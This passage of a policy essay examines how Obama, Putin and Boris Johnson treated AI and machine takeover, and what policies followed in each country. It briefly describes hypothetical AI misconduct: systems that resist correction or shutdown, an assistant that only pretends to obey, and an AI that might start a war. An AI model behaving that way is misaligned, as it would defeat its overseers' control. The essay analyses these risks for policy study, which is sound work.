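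### What followed, and what outlasted Obama

The research plan is the strongest evidence that officials took the long-term problem into account. It lists "goal misspecification", the first step of the takeover argument, among the challenges for safe AI, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the areas that need more investment. Value alignment means getting systems to pursue what people actually want. The plan also quotes the research document attached to the open letter of January 2015. It set directions for agencies but did not tell them how much to spend on this work. The Council reported that federal agencies had invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research in 2015. It recommended a "steady increase" in federal and private funding but gave no figure.

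The White House kept its most definite promise, which was about jobs. The 15th recommendation asked for a further report on AI and the job market by the end of the year, and the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. Obama returned to the theme in his farewell address on 10 January 2017, warning that automation would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete. The administration could produce a report in ten weeks when it cared enough about a question to set a deadline, but it set none for anything to do with general AI.

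Diplomacy moved more slowly. The Council recommended a government-wide strategy for international engagement on AI and listed the countries with which the United States had already held talks: Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy. The list includes none of the three rivals Obama had named to WIRED. The report also mentions wider talks under a UN weapons convention, but those concerned autonomous weapons under an army's command, not machine takeover.

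Ito had praised Obama's "amazing team", and MIT News named three of its members, including Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. They were political appointees and left with Obama when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2017. The new administration was less interested even in the near-term part of the programme. In March its Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI taking over American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar screen.

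The White House turned its attention back to AI in 2018, when it held a summit for American industry. Its *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* lists the summit's topics as research, workforce development, barriers to innovation and uses in particular sectors. Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019. That June his officials updated Obama's research plan, keeping its seven strategies, including the one on safety and security, and adding an eighth on partnerships with companies. The subcommittee also continued, under a new committee of senior officials. Because the Council had made public reporting optional, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the subcommittee kept tracking milestones.

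### A low priority or a dodge?

Obama's remarks meet the first marker of a policy signal reasonably well, because he said what he wanted part of the state to do. He told his security team to worry more about hackers than about machines, which is an instruction even if it meant leaving something alone. For the second marker, he gave no date, sum or responsible body for general AI in the interview, though the report partly fills this gap by naming the subcommittee. The theme he repeated was work, which does not count as repetition about takeover.

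The fourth marker is the clearest success. Officials had written the same ranking and the idea of watching for signs into a report, and the research plan went further than the president had. The fifth marker fails because the October documents cannot have resulted from what Obama said in August. The White House had announced its workshops and a working group on AI in May, three months before the interview. Obama was explaining a policy his staff had already made, and WIRED published his remarks on the day the report came out, one day before a White House conference on new technology.

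Some critics at the time thought the White House was being evasive. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) judged that it had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators, much as Obama had left general AI to the grandchildren. The report mentions that many people compare the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this comparison so feeble that the report's writers must have known better and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He was guessing at private motives from a single phrase, and his guess fits poorly with a report that raises human extinction on its eighth page. The press did take away a soothing message, though, as in the headline "don't worry about killer robots"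 above Mlot (2016), in *White House*.

Taken alone, Obama's joke about the power cord was a deflection, since it closed the subject just as Ito had made it concrete. But he had already given a reason that people could check, an order of priorities, and a sign that would justify changing that order. An expert who disagreed could dispute the estimate that general AI was decades away or the claim that the same policies would suffice. Obama deprioritised machine takeover, but the plan's real weakness was that he and his officials arranged for someone to watch for general AI and left no one preparing for what to do if they saw it.

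Obama's position on regulation later changed. In November 2023 NBC News reported that he had spent months advising Joe Biden's White House on AI. Biden's executive order of that October went beyond a light touch by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Obama's help with the order is consistent with what he told WIRED in 2016, that the government would have to become more involved as the technology matured, but it does not prove that he had come to expect general AI sooner.

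## What did Putin mean by "ruler of the world", and what followed?

Unlike Obama, Vladimir Putin still had years left in office when he spoke about AI on 1 September 2017, so his government had time to act on what he said. His best-known sentence, that the leader in AI would rule the world, was about rivalry between countries. Three weeks later, while visiting an internet company, he made a less famous remark that comes closer to the idea of machine takeover.

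### The lesson in Yaroslavl

Russian schools open on 1 September, the Day of Knowledge, with a general lesson on an uplifting theme. In 2017 Putin gave such a lesson at a careers forum in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. The Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017) announced that large employers, including the space agency Roskosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom, would help gifted pupils choose a profession. Pupils and teachers in 16,000 schools followed the lesson, according to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*.

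Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, reported that Putin spoke for about half an hour and then took questions. She connected the event with the presidential election due the following March. Thousands of people, many of them young, had protested against corruption that spring. The analyst Alexander Baunov told her that the Kremlin was now showing the country another type of young person, creative and upstanding, who did not look for fulfilment in protest. Putin was recruiting future engineers on live video, so he had good reason to make their field sound momentous.

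Putin's lecture was about competition. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He said he meant competitors, not enemies, because a holiday was no time for sad things. He listed promising careers in space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science but did not mention AI, so it presumably came up afterwards, when he talked with the pupils.

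He then told them that AI was the future of all humankind as well as of Russia, and that it brought "colossal opportunities" but also threats that were hard to foresee. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said. He said he did not want anyone to monopolise the field, and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. A longer version of the wire report, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (Associated Press, 2017), adds his forecast that drones would fight wars and that a side whose drones had all been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender".

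Nearly all of Putin's remarks around the "ruler of the world" sentence concern who owns the technology. He spoke of monopolies held by companies and states, know-how shared between countries, and future drones belonging to armies. The sentence itself makes sense only if the winner stays in control of the AI, since nobody could rule the world with machines that no longer obeyed him. Only his mention of unpredictable threats could include machine takeover, and he did not say which threats he meant.

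Some readers have taken "leader" more loosely. A trade-press writer retelling the Associated Press story the same day assumed that Putin meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. A writer for the LSE blogs suggested, more kindly, that Putin was drawing attention to the benefits of AI and to a new generation of leaders in business and society. That reading is unlikely, because he had just spent half an hour of the lesson on Russia's competitors and went on to talk about war.

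Putin's offer to share AI is less generous than it sounds. Russia builds nuclear power stations for other countries, including India and China, but it sells them, and the buyers often depend on Russian fuel and services for decades afterwards. It does not share its nuclear warheads. If Russia treated AI the same way, it would sell the technology on its own terms. The offer also required nothing of Russia unless it took the lead in AI.

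### Where the sentence comes from

The Kremlin's English transcript, as republished by the website Russialist, does not contain the "ruler of the world" sentence. The transcript is headed "Opening remarks" and ends where the lecture ends, with a suggestion that pupils write essays about Russia in the 2040s and 2050s, so the omission is not suspicious. English-speaking readers therefore know the remark through journalists. The most quoted version came from RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, according to EWDN. The Associated Press made its own translation, which refers to "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere".

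The two translations are so close that there is little doubt about what he said. Russian news reports gave the phrase as *vlastelin mira*. The Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings* uses *vlastelin* for "lord", so "lord of the world" would be an equally fair translation, though more theatrical.

Other outlets introduced small mistakes when they repeated the story. The trade-press version placed the lesson in Moscow, probably because the wire story was filed from there, and the copy on the Fox News website is dated 19 September, eighteen days late. Quoting the "ruler of the world" sentence without the two that followed it changed the meaning more. It sounds like a plan for Russian domination when quoted alone, but in context it sounds more like the complaint of a country that expected somebody else to win.

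### "Eat us"

On 21 September 2017 Putin toured the Moscow headquarters of Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine. Arkady Volozh, the head of the company, was explaining what AI could do when Putin asked him when it would "eat us". Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed* recounted that Volozh paused and replied, "I hope never". Volozh added that AI was not the first machine to do something better than people. He said that an excavator digs better than a person with a shovel and a car moves faster, but excavators do not eat anybody. Putin answered, "they don't think".

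Almost everything else about the visit was controlled. The Moscow Times' *Here's What You Missed From Putin's Visit to Yandex* cited reports that staff had to stay in their seats for the last half hour before he arrived, with no bathroom breaks, and that the Kremlin had asked for "young and optimistic faces". Putin also spoke to Alisa, the company's new voice assistant. Its engineers told him that they had first trained it on Russian classics, which made it sound depressed. He asked Alisa whether they were mistreating it, and when it gave a vague reply he joked that it refused to answer.

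The Presidential Library's *The President of Russia* (2017) gives an official account of the day. It covers the search engine, the voice assistant and a prototype driverless car, but omits the exchange with Volozh. The account is so short that the omission proves little, though it suggests that nobody in the Kremlin regarded the question as a statement of policy.

This exchange was still the closest Putin came to the takeover argument in 2017. His question was a joke, and leaders usually let such jokes close the subject, but Putin did not accept Volozh's reassuring comparison to an excavator. His objection concerned the point most important to that argument, which is about machines that can plan. The tour then moved on, and he did not pursue his doubt by asking for advice or giving an instruction.

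### The strategy of 2019

Putin first held a meeting devoted to AI on 30 May 2019, twenty months after his remark in Yaroslavl. He met officials and business leaders, including German Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, at School 21, a centre for training programmers in Moscow. TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* quoted him as saying that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world". In 2017 he had said this of whoever led in AI. His remedy for such a monopoly was Russian "technological sovereignty", which he said the economy and the country's defence both needed.

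This time he also demanded a significant increase in research funding, including for AI built by analogy with the human brain. In TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019), a deputy prime minister, Maksim Akimov, estimated that a federal AI project would cost about $1.3 billion over six years if the government approved it. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) called it somewhat surprising that Putin also asked for the protection of intellectual property and civil rights. Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019) reported that Putin assigned Sberbank to combine the various proposals. The bank's draft focused on science, universities and health care.

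Putin approved the finished strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. An English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The strategy runs to 2030, and it deals with general AI directly under the name "strong" AI. Three passages matter here:

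- **What it is.** Existing systems are "weak" because they solve only highly specialised problems. Strong AI would be able, like a person, to solve varied problems, to think, to interact and to adapt to changing conditions (paragraph 9).
- **What it might do.** Creating it may bring improvements in key areas of life and also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that come with AI (also paragraph 9).
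- **What Russia should do about it.** Basic research must aim at new scientific results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence" (paragraph 30). Priorities include systems that teach themselves and break difficult tasks into parts without help, and computer models of collective decision-making in a beehive or an anthill.

Putin's officials set out to build general AI, which Obama's had treated as a distant possibility for someone to watch. Their strategy does not mention loss of control, and the harms in paragraph 9 come from social upheaval, so a reader worried about takeover would find little of relevance. The security principle in paragraph 19 forbids using AI to harm people intentionally and requires the state to prevent and minimise the risks of "negative consequences", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything, including a system that resists correction.

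Two other provisions come somewhat closer. The government may let automated systems make individual decisions, except where these could infringe people's rights or where the task is to protect the public and the nation, which limits how much authority officials can hand to machines. The strategy also orders research to forecast AI's development and its social and ethical effects, and requires officials to take the results into account. This resembles the monitoring that Obama's officials had set up, except that the strategy sets no milestones to watch for.

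The two governments' documents differ on the interpretability of neural networks. The Russian strategy describes these networks as extremely difficult to interpret, meaning that people cannot easily tell how they reach their results. It treats this as a reason why people trust AI too little, and therefore as an obstacle to adoption. For a safety researcher, the same difficulty makes it harder to know whether a system is pursuing the goal its builders intended.

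### What the government paid for

In the decree, Putin told the government to approve a federal AI project by 15 December 2019. The final version came about a year late and much reduced. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, reports that an early plan came to about 392 billion roubles and Sberbank's first draft of the project to 120 billion. The government settled on 36.3 billion for 2021 to 2024, including 29.4 billion from the federal budget. A Russian commentator blamed the cost of the Covid pandemic.

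This was about half a billion dollars over four years at the exchange rate of the time. US agencies had reported spending more than twice as much on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different things and neither includes secret military work, but it does not suggest that the Russian government was spending as though AI would decide who ruled the world.

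The largest items were pilot projects in industry (10.2 billion roubles), research centres (7.3 billion), grants to at least 569 small businesses (7.1 billion) and specialised hardware (6 billion). The government set aside 300 million roubles for a campaign to raise public confidence in AI, meant to reach 32 million people. It also budgeted 900 million roubles for miscellaneous work that included a public discussion of AI ethics. CNA's list has no item for keeping advanced systems under human control.

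*Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Ministry of Economic Development notice translated by CSET, announced an AI subcommittee chaired jointly by the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Gref. Gref's bank, which had drafted the strategy, would therefore help oversee it.

### "Can machines stage an uprising?"

Putin gave his fullest public answer on machine takeover on 4 December 2020, speaking by video to Sberbank's annual conference. He addressed the question "Can machines stage an uprising?" According to the Kremlin's English text, reprinted by CNA, he said that powerful AI implied machines that learn by themselves, and that this did bring dangers. He compared AI with the internet, where he said the laws and moral standards humanity had worked out over thousands of years still had to apply. He added that it was up to each person how carefully to use AI, as with nuclear energy,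 and that people should think in advance of ways to neutralise the risks.

Putin had moved from machines that rebel to people who are careless, and later in the speech he returned to control. He said machines would control people "to a large extent", as many modern devices already did, but in the end people had to control the machines, and "we need to learn how". The Russian is a little stronger than the official English translation, which uses "master" for what people need to do with the technology. The extracts in CCT's *Человек должен контролировать машины* (2022), a Russian magazine article whose title means "Man must control the machines", use *podchinit' sebe*, which means to subordinate it to ourselves.

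In the same speech, Putin urged scientists to search boldly for strong AI, which he described as a machine that "will solve any issues better than a human" and constantly improves itself. This description is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Putin wanted it built in Russia and expected "incredible discoveries" from it. He did not suggest that the search should wait for a way to control such a machine, or for anything else.

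Putin told the government to submit a draft law on access to large datasets by the first quarter of 2021, and asked universities to update their computing courses by the start of the next academic year. He set no task for controlling self-improving machines and named nobody to be responsible for it.

At the same event, a virtual assistant called Afina asked Putin whether an AI could be president. According to Interfax's *Putin explains why AI cannot yet run country* (2020), he hoped not, or "at any rate, not yet". He said that AI had no heart, soul, compassion or conscience, and that a president sometimes has to make decisions on pensions or health care that look irrational, because he makes them for living people with their own history and expectations. When a Swiss scientist compared present-day AI to a young child, Putin replied that children cannot be elected president, but that they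 would grow up and create a new environment for humankind. He proposed that everyone agree the matter was "currently irrelevant", and added, "But we shall see."

Sberbank had got the question from GPT-3, a language model made by the American company OpenAI. In TASS's *Artificial intelligence generates question to Putin regarding AI becoming president*, Gref said that his staff had asked the model for a question that would interest both people and AI. It produced three questions and marked one as the priority.

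Putin gave a reason that others could dispute, but it was a reason for people not to choose a machine to govern them. A takeover happens without anyone choosing it, and the machine's lack of conscience would make the takeover worse but no less likely.

### Two subjects, two results

The five markers give very different results depending on which of Putin's subjects one applies them to.

| Marker | Russia should lead in AI | People should keep control of AI |
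|---|---|---|
| Says what the state will do | Fund research, secure home-grown technology | "Think in advance" about risks |
| Names a body, date or sum | Sberbank, a deadline in December 2019, later 36.3 billion roubles | None |
| Leader repeats it | 2017, 2019 and again in 2023 | 2017 (as a joke) and 2020 |
| Officials write it down | National strategy and federal project | A clause in a voluntary code |
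| Something new follows | Yes, after May 2019 | Little that outsiders can see |

Sberbank and other Russian companies and institutes signed the code, a voluntary set of ethical principles for AI, in October 2021. One short clause on systems that improve themselves encourages developers to work together to prevent threats from strong AI, and places the use of such AI under state control. The clause is the best evidence that anyone in Russia turned Putin's words about control into a written principle, but its link to his speech is a guess.

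The May 2019 meeting is a far better signal on AI leadership than the 2017 lesson in Yaroslavl, where Putin named no agency or sum of money. Hardly anyone outside Russia quotes the meeting, however. Some of what followed was already under way before the lesson. EWDN noted that the defence ministry had announced in April 2017 that the army would receive AI-powered robotic units by 2025, and that a military commission had announced similar plans in 2015. Russia's AI strategy cites presidential decrees on science and on the information society from December 2016 and May 2017. By the 2019 meeting, as Putin himself observed, many other countries had published AI strategies, so Russia might well have written one even without the 2017 lesson.

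Putin's remarks after 2022 were similar. In November 2023 he warned against letting the West monopolise AI and promised a more ambitious strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*. He approved the strategy the following February. In December 2024 he told the Sberbank conference that more and more experts expected strong AI to emerge, meaning technologies that would outperform people in key activities (TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon*). In August 2026 he asked a young scientist in Novosibirsk what threats AI posed, and said he worried that it would split people into an intellectual elite and a majority who "just press buttons" while their grey matter shrank (NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking*, 2026).

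### How one sentence came to stand for an arms race

Elon Musk responded to the Yaroslavl remark on Twitter within days. He wrote "It begins," then predicted that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". Musk had been warning about AI takeover for three years, and in another message he suggested that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that striking first was the best way to win. The previous month, he and more than a hundred other technology leaders had asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, so the subject was already familiar to journalists.

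WIRED opened its September story on military AI by saying that Russian pupils had started the year "with tips on planetary domination". CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), a post on a Californian university's blog, reprinted only that opening. Putin's sentence, too, was generally repeated without the text around it.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) opens with Putin's remark and credits him with bringing AI out of the laboratories and the Pentagon basement to the forefront of international politics. Horowitz took the rivalry seriously but did not think it would look like earlier arms races. In September 2018 he argued in *The Algorithms of August* (CNAS) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a battleship. So many people can use it for so many purposes that there would be many races, some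 of them involving small countries or armed groups. If he was right, leading in AI would not make a country ruler of the world, just as several countries led in different branches of electrical engineering and none came to rule the world because of it.

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), were more worried about the talk of a race itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they accepted that such talk reflected real changes, such as China's stated ambition to lead. But they warned that both the talk and an actual race could reward people for cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They had written the paper by November 2017, and it shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics.

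A story about a race could do the same damage as a race. Suppose that two governments each plan to test a new system for a year before using it, and each hears that the other is in a hurry and will skip the tests. Neither report is true, but a government that believes the report expects to finish a year behind if it keeps testing, so both drop the tests. Each then sees the other rushing and concludes that the report was right. Putin's sentence could contribute to machine takeover in this way, even though it does not mention takeover, because the dropped tests may be the ones that would have shown whether the system accepts correction.

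Paul Scharre, a military technology analyst, made much the same case to a wider audience in *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019). He too opened with Putin, and reported that Putin's view had become common in the world's capitals. He argued that the idea of an AI arms race misrepresented the risks, and that each country had less to fear from falling behind than from a general rush to deploy unsafe systems.

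*Mainframes* (CSET, 2020) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period to measure how often they framed AI as a competition. It also recorded who used this framing and for what purpose. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because overall coverage of AI grew faster.

One recorded purpose of the race frame was motivation, as when a senator tries to win votes for a budget by warning that a rival is pulling ahead. Among institutions outside the United States, the French and Russian governments used the frame this way most often. Putin's lesson fits this purpose, since he was urging pupils to study harder. Another purpose was critique. An article such as Scharre's, which repeats the race language to attack it, still adds to the count, so the totals measure how much people talked about a race and overstate how many believed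 in one.

A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four ways of writing about AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common. Neither study tested whether Putin's words affected how often articles described AI as a competition, and both study periods begin five years before he spoke.

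People who thought the race was real could point to evidence other than Putin's remark. In July 2017, several weeks before the lesson in Yaroslavl, China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes and the Pentagon had its own AI strategy. A writer for Defense One (2018) thought it unlikely that any major military would accept limits on such an important and fast-moving technology, because states did not trust one another and it would be very hard to check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement. The writer recommended practical steps to reduce the risks instead.

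The main argument that people overused the quotation is that Putin led a country with little prospect of winning the AI race. Russian experts whom CNA cited in 2020 named the United States and China as the two AI superpowers and admitted that Russia lagged behind both, and behind other countries in Europe and Asia. Nocetti (2020) called his study of Russia's part in the race *The Outsider*. Russia's weak position helps to explain why Putin kept warning against monopoly. The line has since become a stock quotation, appearing in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*. It is much weaker evidence of an arms race than China's plan or the Pentagon's strategy, which committed governments with the means to compete.

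## What did Boris Johnson tell the United Nations in 2019, and what came of it?

Boris Johnson spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly in New York on 24 September 2019, two months after he became prime minister. His remarks were part of a prepared speech about technology, whereas Obama had discussed machine takeover in an interview and Putin had joked about it on a company tour. Johnson ended the speech by inviting other governments to a summit in London the following year.

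### The day of the speech

Earlier that day, the UK Supreme Court had ruled that Johnson acted unlawfully when he suspended Parliament in the weeks before Britain was due to leave the European Union. Opposition MPs wanted him to resign. In New York, he did not mention the ruling, and he cut his trip short to fly home. The Journal's *Amidst crisis at home, Johnson talks 'limbless chickens' and 'pink-eyed terminators'*, an AFP report, described a late-night address to a largely deserted hall. AFP said the speech lasted 20 minutes, but the recording listed in the United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2019) lasts 16 minutes and 37 seconds.

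Nobody has shown that Johnson changed his theme to robots that day to avoid talking about the judges, though he did avoid them. The theme was not new for a British prime minister. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the UN in Britain, pointed out that his predecessor, Theresa May, had committed the country to international leadership in "ethical AI" at Davos in 2018. The charity was glad to hear a speech on a specific subject, since most leaders give the Assembly something general and often rote.

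### From Google to the terminators

After a few lines on the Gulf and the Middle East, Johnson said that a "gathering force" was reshaping the future of every country in the Assembly. He said that earlier scientific revolutions, such as print and the steam engine, had given people new tools "which we controlled", but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age".

Johnson then turned to how hard it is to hide one's thoughts from Google, though his speech up to that point had seemed to be leading to machine takeover. He said that sensors in smart cities could keep every citizen under surveillance, and that mattresses, fridges and front doors would record their owners' habits and send them to "some great cloud of data". He called data the crude oil of the modern economy and said that nobody knew who should own it or who decided how to use it. In all these examples, people had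 lost control over information about themselves to companies and governments.

Johnson said that a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "will pretend to take orders" while it watches its owner. Researchers who worry about takeover also worry about systems that only appear to obey. But Johnson's Alexa spies for whoever collects the recordings, so somebody is still giving it orders.

Johnson then asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage, insurance or surgery, and "How do you plead with an algorithm?" He was complaining that people had no appeal. That is a real loss for a borrower, but a law can deal with it by requiring the bank to employ someone who can overrule the computer. European data protection law, which still applied in Britain, already gave people a limited right to a human review. Johnson did not raise the further possibility that a country that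 handed over enough of these decisions might struggle to take them back.

Johnson used the term AI only once, about a third of the way through the speech. He asked whether it would bring robots to wash and look after the elderly, or "pink eyed terminators" from the future who had come to "cull the human race". In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network turns on the people who built it, so the image refers to machine takeover. UNA-UK, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, took the remark as a hint that Johnson was interested in such a treaty. That reading was generous, because he did not mention weapons in the speech.

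Johnson then asked similar questions about two other technologies. He asked whether synthetic biology would restore people's livers or put "terrifying limbless chickens" on their tables, and whether nanotechnology would beat disease or leave tiny robots to multiply inside human cells, another scenario in which nobody controls the machines. He gave no sign that he thought terminators were more likely than limbless chickens. According to the timings in Rev's *Boris Johnson Speech Transcript* (2019), he spent less than 50 seconds on all three technologies, after more than three and a half minutes on data, surveillance and automated decisions.

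Johnson then told the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire for mankind. Zeus chained him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver each time it grew back, which Johnson called "a bit like the experience of Brexit". He said people had always been wary of technical progress. In 1829 they thought the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive, and in 2019 opponents of vaccination were endangering their own children. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said.

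Johnson backed up his optimism with examples, two of which addressed questions he had just asked. He answered the fear of tiny robots in our cells by describing medical robots that swim through the blood and attack cancer, and he more or less answered the worry about synthetic biology by citing genome sequencing. He also praised cochlear implants, a phone app for blind people and a 3D-printed rocket engine. He never returned to AI or answered his question about terminators.

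Johnson's main conclusion was about political freedom. He said the choice was between "an Orwellian world, designed for censorship, repression and control" and one of emancipation and debate. He feared that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would come to mean nothing unless new technology reflected its spirit.

### The published text and the spoken one

The government published the speech the next day, and its text differs very little from Rev's transcript of what Johnson said aloud. At the podium he called his theme "slightly gloomy", mentioned Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, and reminded the audience of an earlier joke about hangovers. He also qualified his boast that London had once had more Michelin-starred restaurants than Paris, conceding that this might have been shortly before he was mayor. The sentence about the terminators is the same in both versions. The published text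 refers to tiny robots in the crevices of our "cells", while the transcript has "souls", which looks like a mishearing.

The comparison is of limited use because the published text is probably not the script he took to New York. It includes an aside about audience members working on their iPads as he spoke, which suggests that somebody revised it afterwards. The comparison still confirms that the government kept everything he said about AI and governance in the official version.

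### Who wrote it?

No public evidence shows who drafted the speech. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, is a natural guess, because he had blogged about the safety of general AI before he entered Downing Street. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*, Cummings (2021) described his move as a chance to "improve science, defence, Whitehall and more". That fits an interest in technology policy but does not tie him to the speech. If he did work on it, it is a little odd that general AI got only a film joke, although advisers are sometimes overruled.

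The style is slight further evidence of who wrote the speech. Johnson studied classics at university, and AFP called Greek mythology one of his favourite subjects, so the eagle and the liver were probably his own idea. The governance passage is much plainer, and he delivered it almost word for word. Officials may have written it, or Johnson may have been careful with the part that other governments could hold him to.

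### What he asked governments to do

Johnson made four requests and one offer:

- Technologies should be "designed from the outset for freedom, openness and pluralism", with safeguards, so that they "reflect our values by design".
- Everyone should be able to see the ethical judgements that go into a design.
- Countries that share these values should speak up "more loudly in the standards bodies that write the rules".
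- "Above all", countries should agree "a common set of global principles" to guide the development of emerging technology.
- Britain would host a summit in London in 2020 and try to assemble "the broadest possible coalition" for this work.

He also wanted "the right balance" between innovation and regulation, and between private enterprise and government oversight, without saying where it lay.

None of the proposals is about machine takeover, but some come closer to it than others. Johnson's "values by design" was about which values designers choose, though the phrase sounds very like the value alignment in Obama's research plan. The takeover argument starts with designers who may have chosen good values and still failed to get them into the machine.

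Transparency has a similar limit, because a company can publish every ethical judgement it made and still not know what its system has learned. Putin's officials described this problem in Russia's AI strategy about two weeks after Johnson's speech.

The standards bodies are the most promising item on the list. A safety standard can require a lawnmower to stop when its owner lets go of the handle, and engineers could in principle write a comparable standard for AI systems that resist correction. They would first have to know how to build a system that meets it, and somebody would have to request the standard. Global principles could also help if they discouraged countries from skipping safety tests to get ahead of one another. But the principles Johnson had in mind came from the Universal Declaration, and he quoted its articles on opinion, privacy and information. A system could comply with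 all of those for years before anyone found out whether it would resist being switched off.

### The summit that did not take place in 2020

Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* reported Johnson's invitation as a plan to agree rules for emerging technology. An MP soon asked the government what it was planning and how it would ensure that the event represented public opinion. According to *Technology* (2019), a page on Parallel Parliament, which reprints parliamentary questions, the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden replied on 21 October that planning was "ongoing" and that the government would seek participation from academia, industry and civil society. He promised further details "in due course" but did not address public opinion. The site also records that the digital department, asked the same question, had replied that it ran out of time to answer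 before Parliament's next suspension.

Those details do not seem to have appeared. Johnson called an election for December, took Britain out of the European Union at the end of January 2020, and then had to deal with Covid. The pandemic is a good excuse for not holding a large international meeting that year. Britain was also due to host the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November, and on 1 April the government postponed it until 2021 (Lawless and Jordans, 2020, *UN climate summit postponed until 2021 because of COVID-19*). The government seems to have made no such announcement about the technology summit, which suggests that the plans had not got very far.

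Johnson did bring technology companies together in March 2020, but to ask for engineers and data tools to fight the coronavirus. IT Pro's *Prime Minister Boris Johnson calls for tech to support coronavirus battle* listed DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple among about 30 companies at the Downing Street meeting.

Johnson addressed the General Assembly again in September 2020, by video, about Covid and how to prevent the next pandemic. United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2020) gives the speech's length as 17 minutes and 20 seconds, slightly longer than his 2019 speech on technology.

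### The Future Tech Forum

The idea of a technology summit came back in 2021, when Britain held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies. In April the group's digital ministers listed a Future Tech Forum, planned for September, as one of their next milestones (UK G7 Presidency, 2021). In June the G7 leaders welcomed the plan in a communiqué quoted in Boston Global Forum's *From G7 Summit Cornwall 2021* (2021). The forum took place at the Science Museum in London on 29 and 30 November.

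Nadine Dorries, who had become digital secretary in September, opened the forum. In her speech, *Future Tech Forum*, she told the delegates that the prime minister had "announced this summit in his speech to the UN General Assembly in 2019". This is the best evidence that anything came of Johnson's speech, since a member of his own cabinet made the connection in public, though she had a reason to present the forum as a promise kept. Her department's later account, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, describes the forum as a commitment under the G7 presidency and leaves out the UN speech. Both accounts may be true, since the presidency obliged Britain to host meetings and one of them could also fulfil Johnson's unkept promise.

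Johnson had invited all 193 members of the General Assembly, but delegates to the forum came from "over 20 like-minded democratic countries", according to the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), a statement issued a few days afterwards. About 200 people took part, some of them online. Dorries still called it "the broadest possible coalition", although a guest list of democracies excluded China, the main rival to the United States in AI. That exclusion is defensible for a discussion of censorship, which China practises on a large scale, but an agreement about controlling very capable machines would be worth much less without China.

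The delegates also did not agree on the global principles that Johnson had wanted "above all". The Chair's Report lists questions for governments near its end, including what their shared principles are. In its December statement, the government had promised to explore "future meetings of a similar nature". By the time it published the report in 2022, it was calling the forum "a one-off event", though it planned to continue the discussion with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

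Delegates talked about health, climate change, data and the future of the internet. AI came up as a way to diagnose cancer earlier or to charge electric cars when green power is cheapest. One session dealt with "human augmentation", such as gene editing, and its ethical problems. The Chair's Report contains nothing on general AI or loss of control.

Dorries went further than the programme in her opening speech, when she said, "Almost all experts think that within this century" machines will be more intelligent than humans. That overstated the agreement among experts, whose estimates ranged from a few years to centuries or never. Her claim was also far more specific than anything Johnson had told the UN. Yet she concluded from it only that governments were understandably racing to set rules for the digital age. The dangers she then listed were misinformation, online abuse and repression.

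### One sentence about general AI

On 22 September 2021, two months before the forum, the UK government published a ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy*. Near the end of the chapter on governance, officials wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world. A non-aligned system has goals other than the ones people want it to have. The government had acknowledged the central worry of the takeover argument in an official policy document fourteen months before ChatGPT was released.

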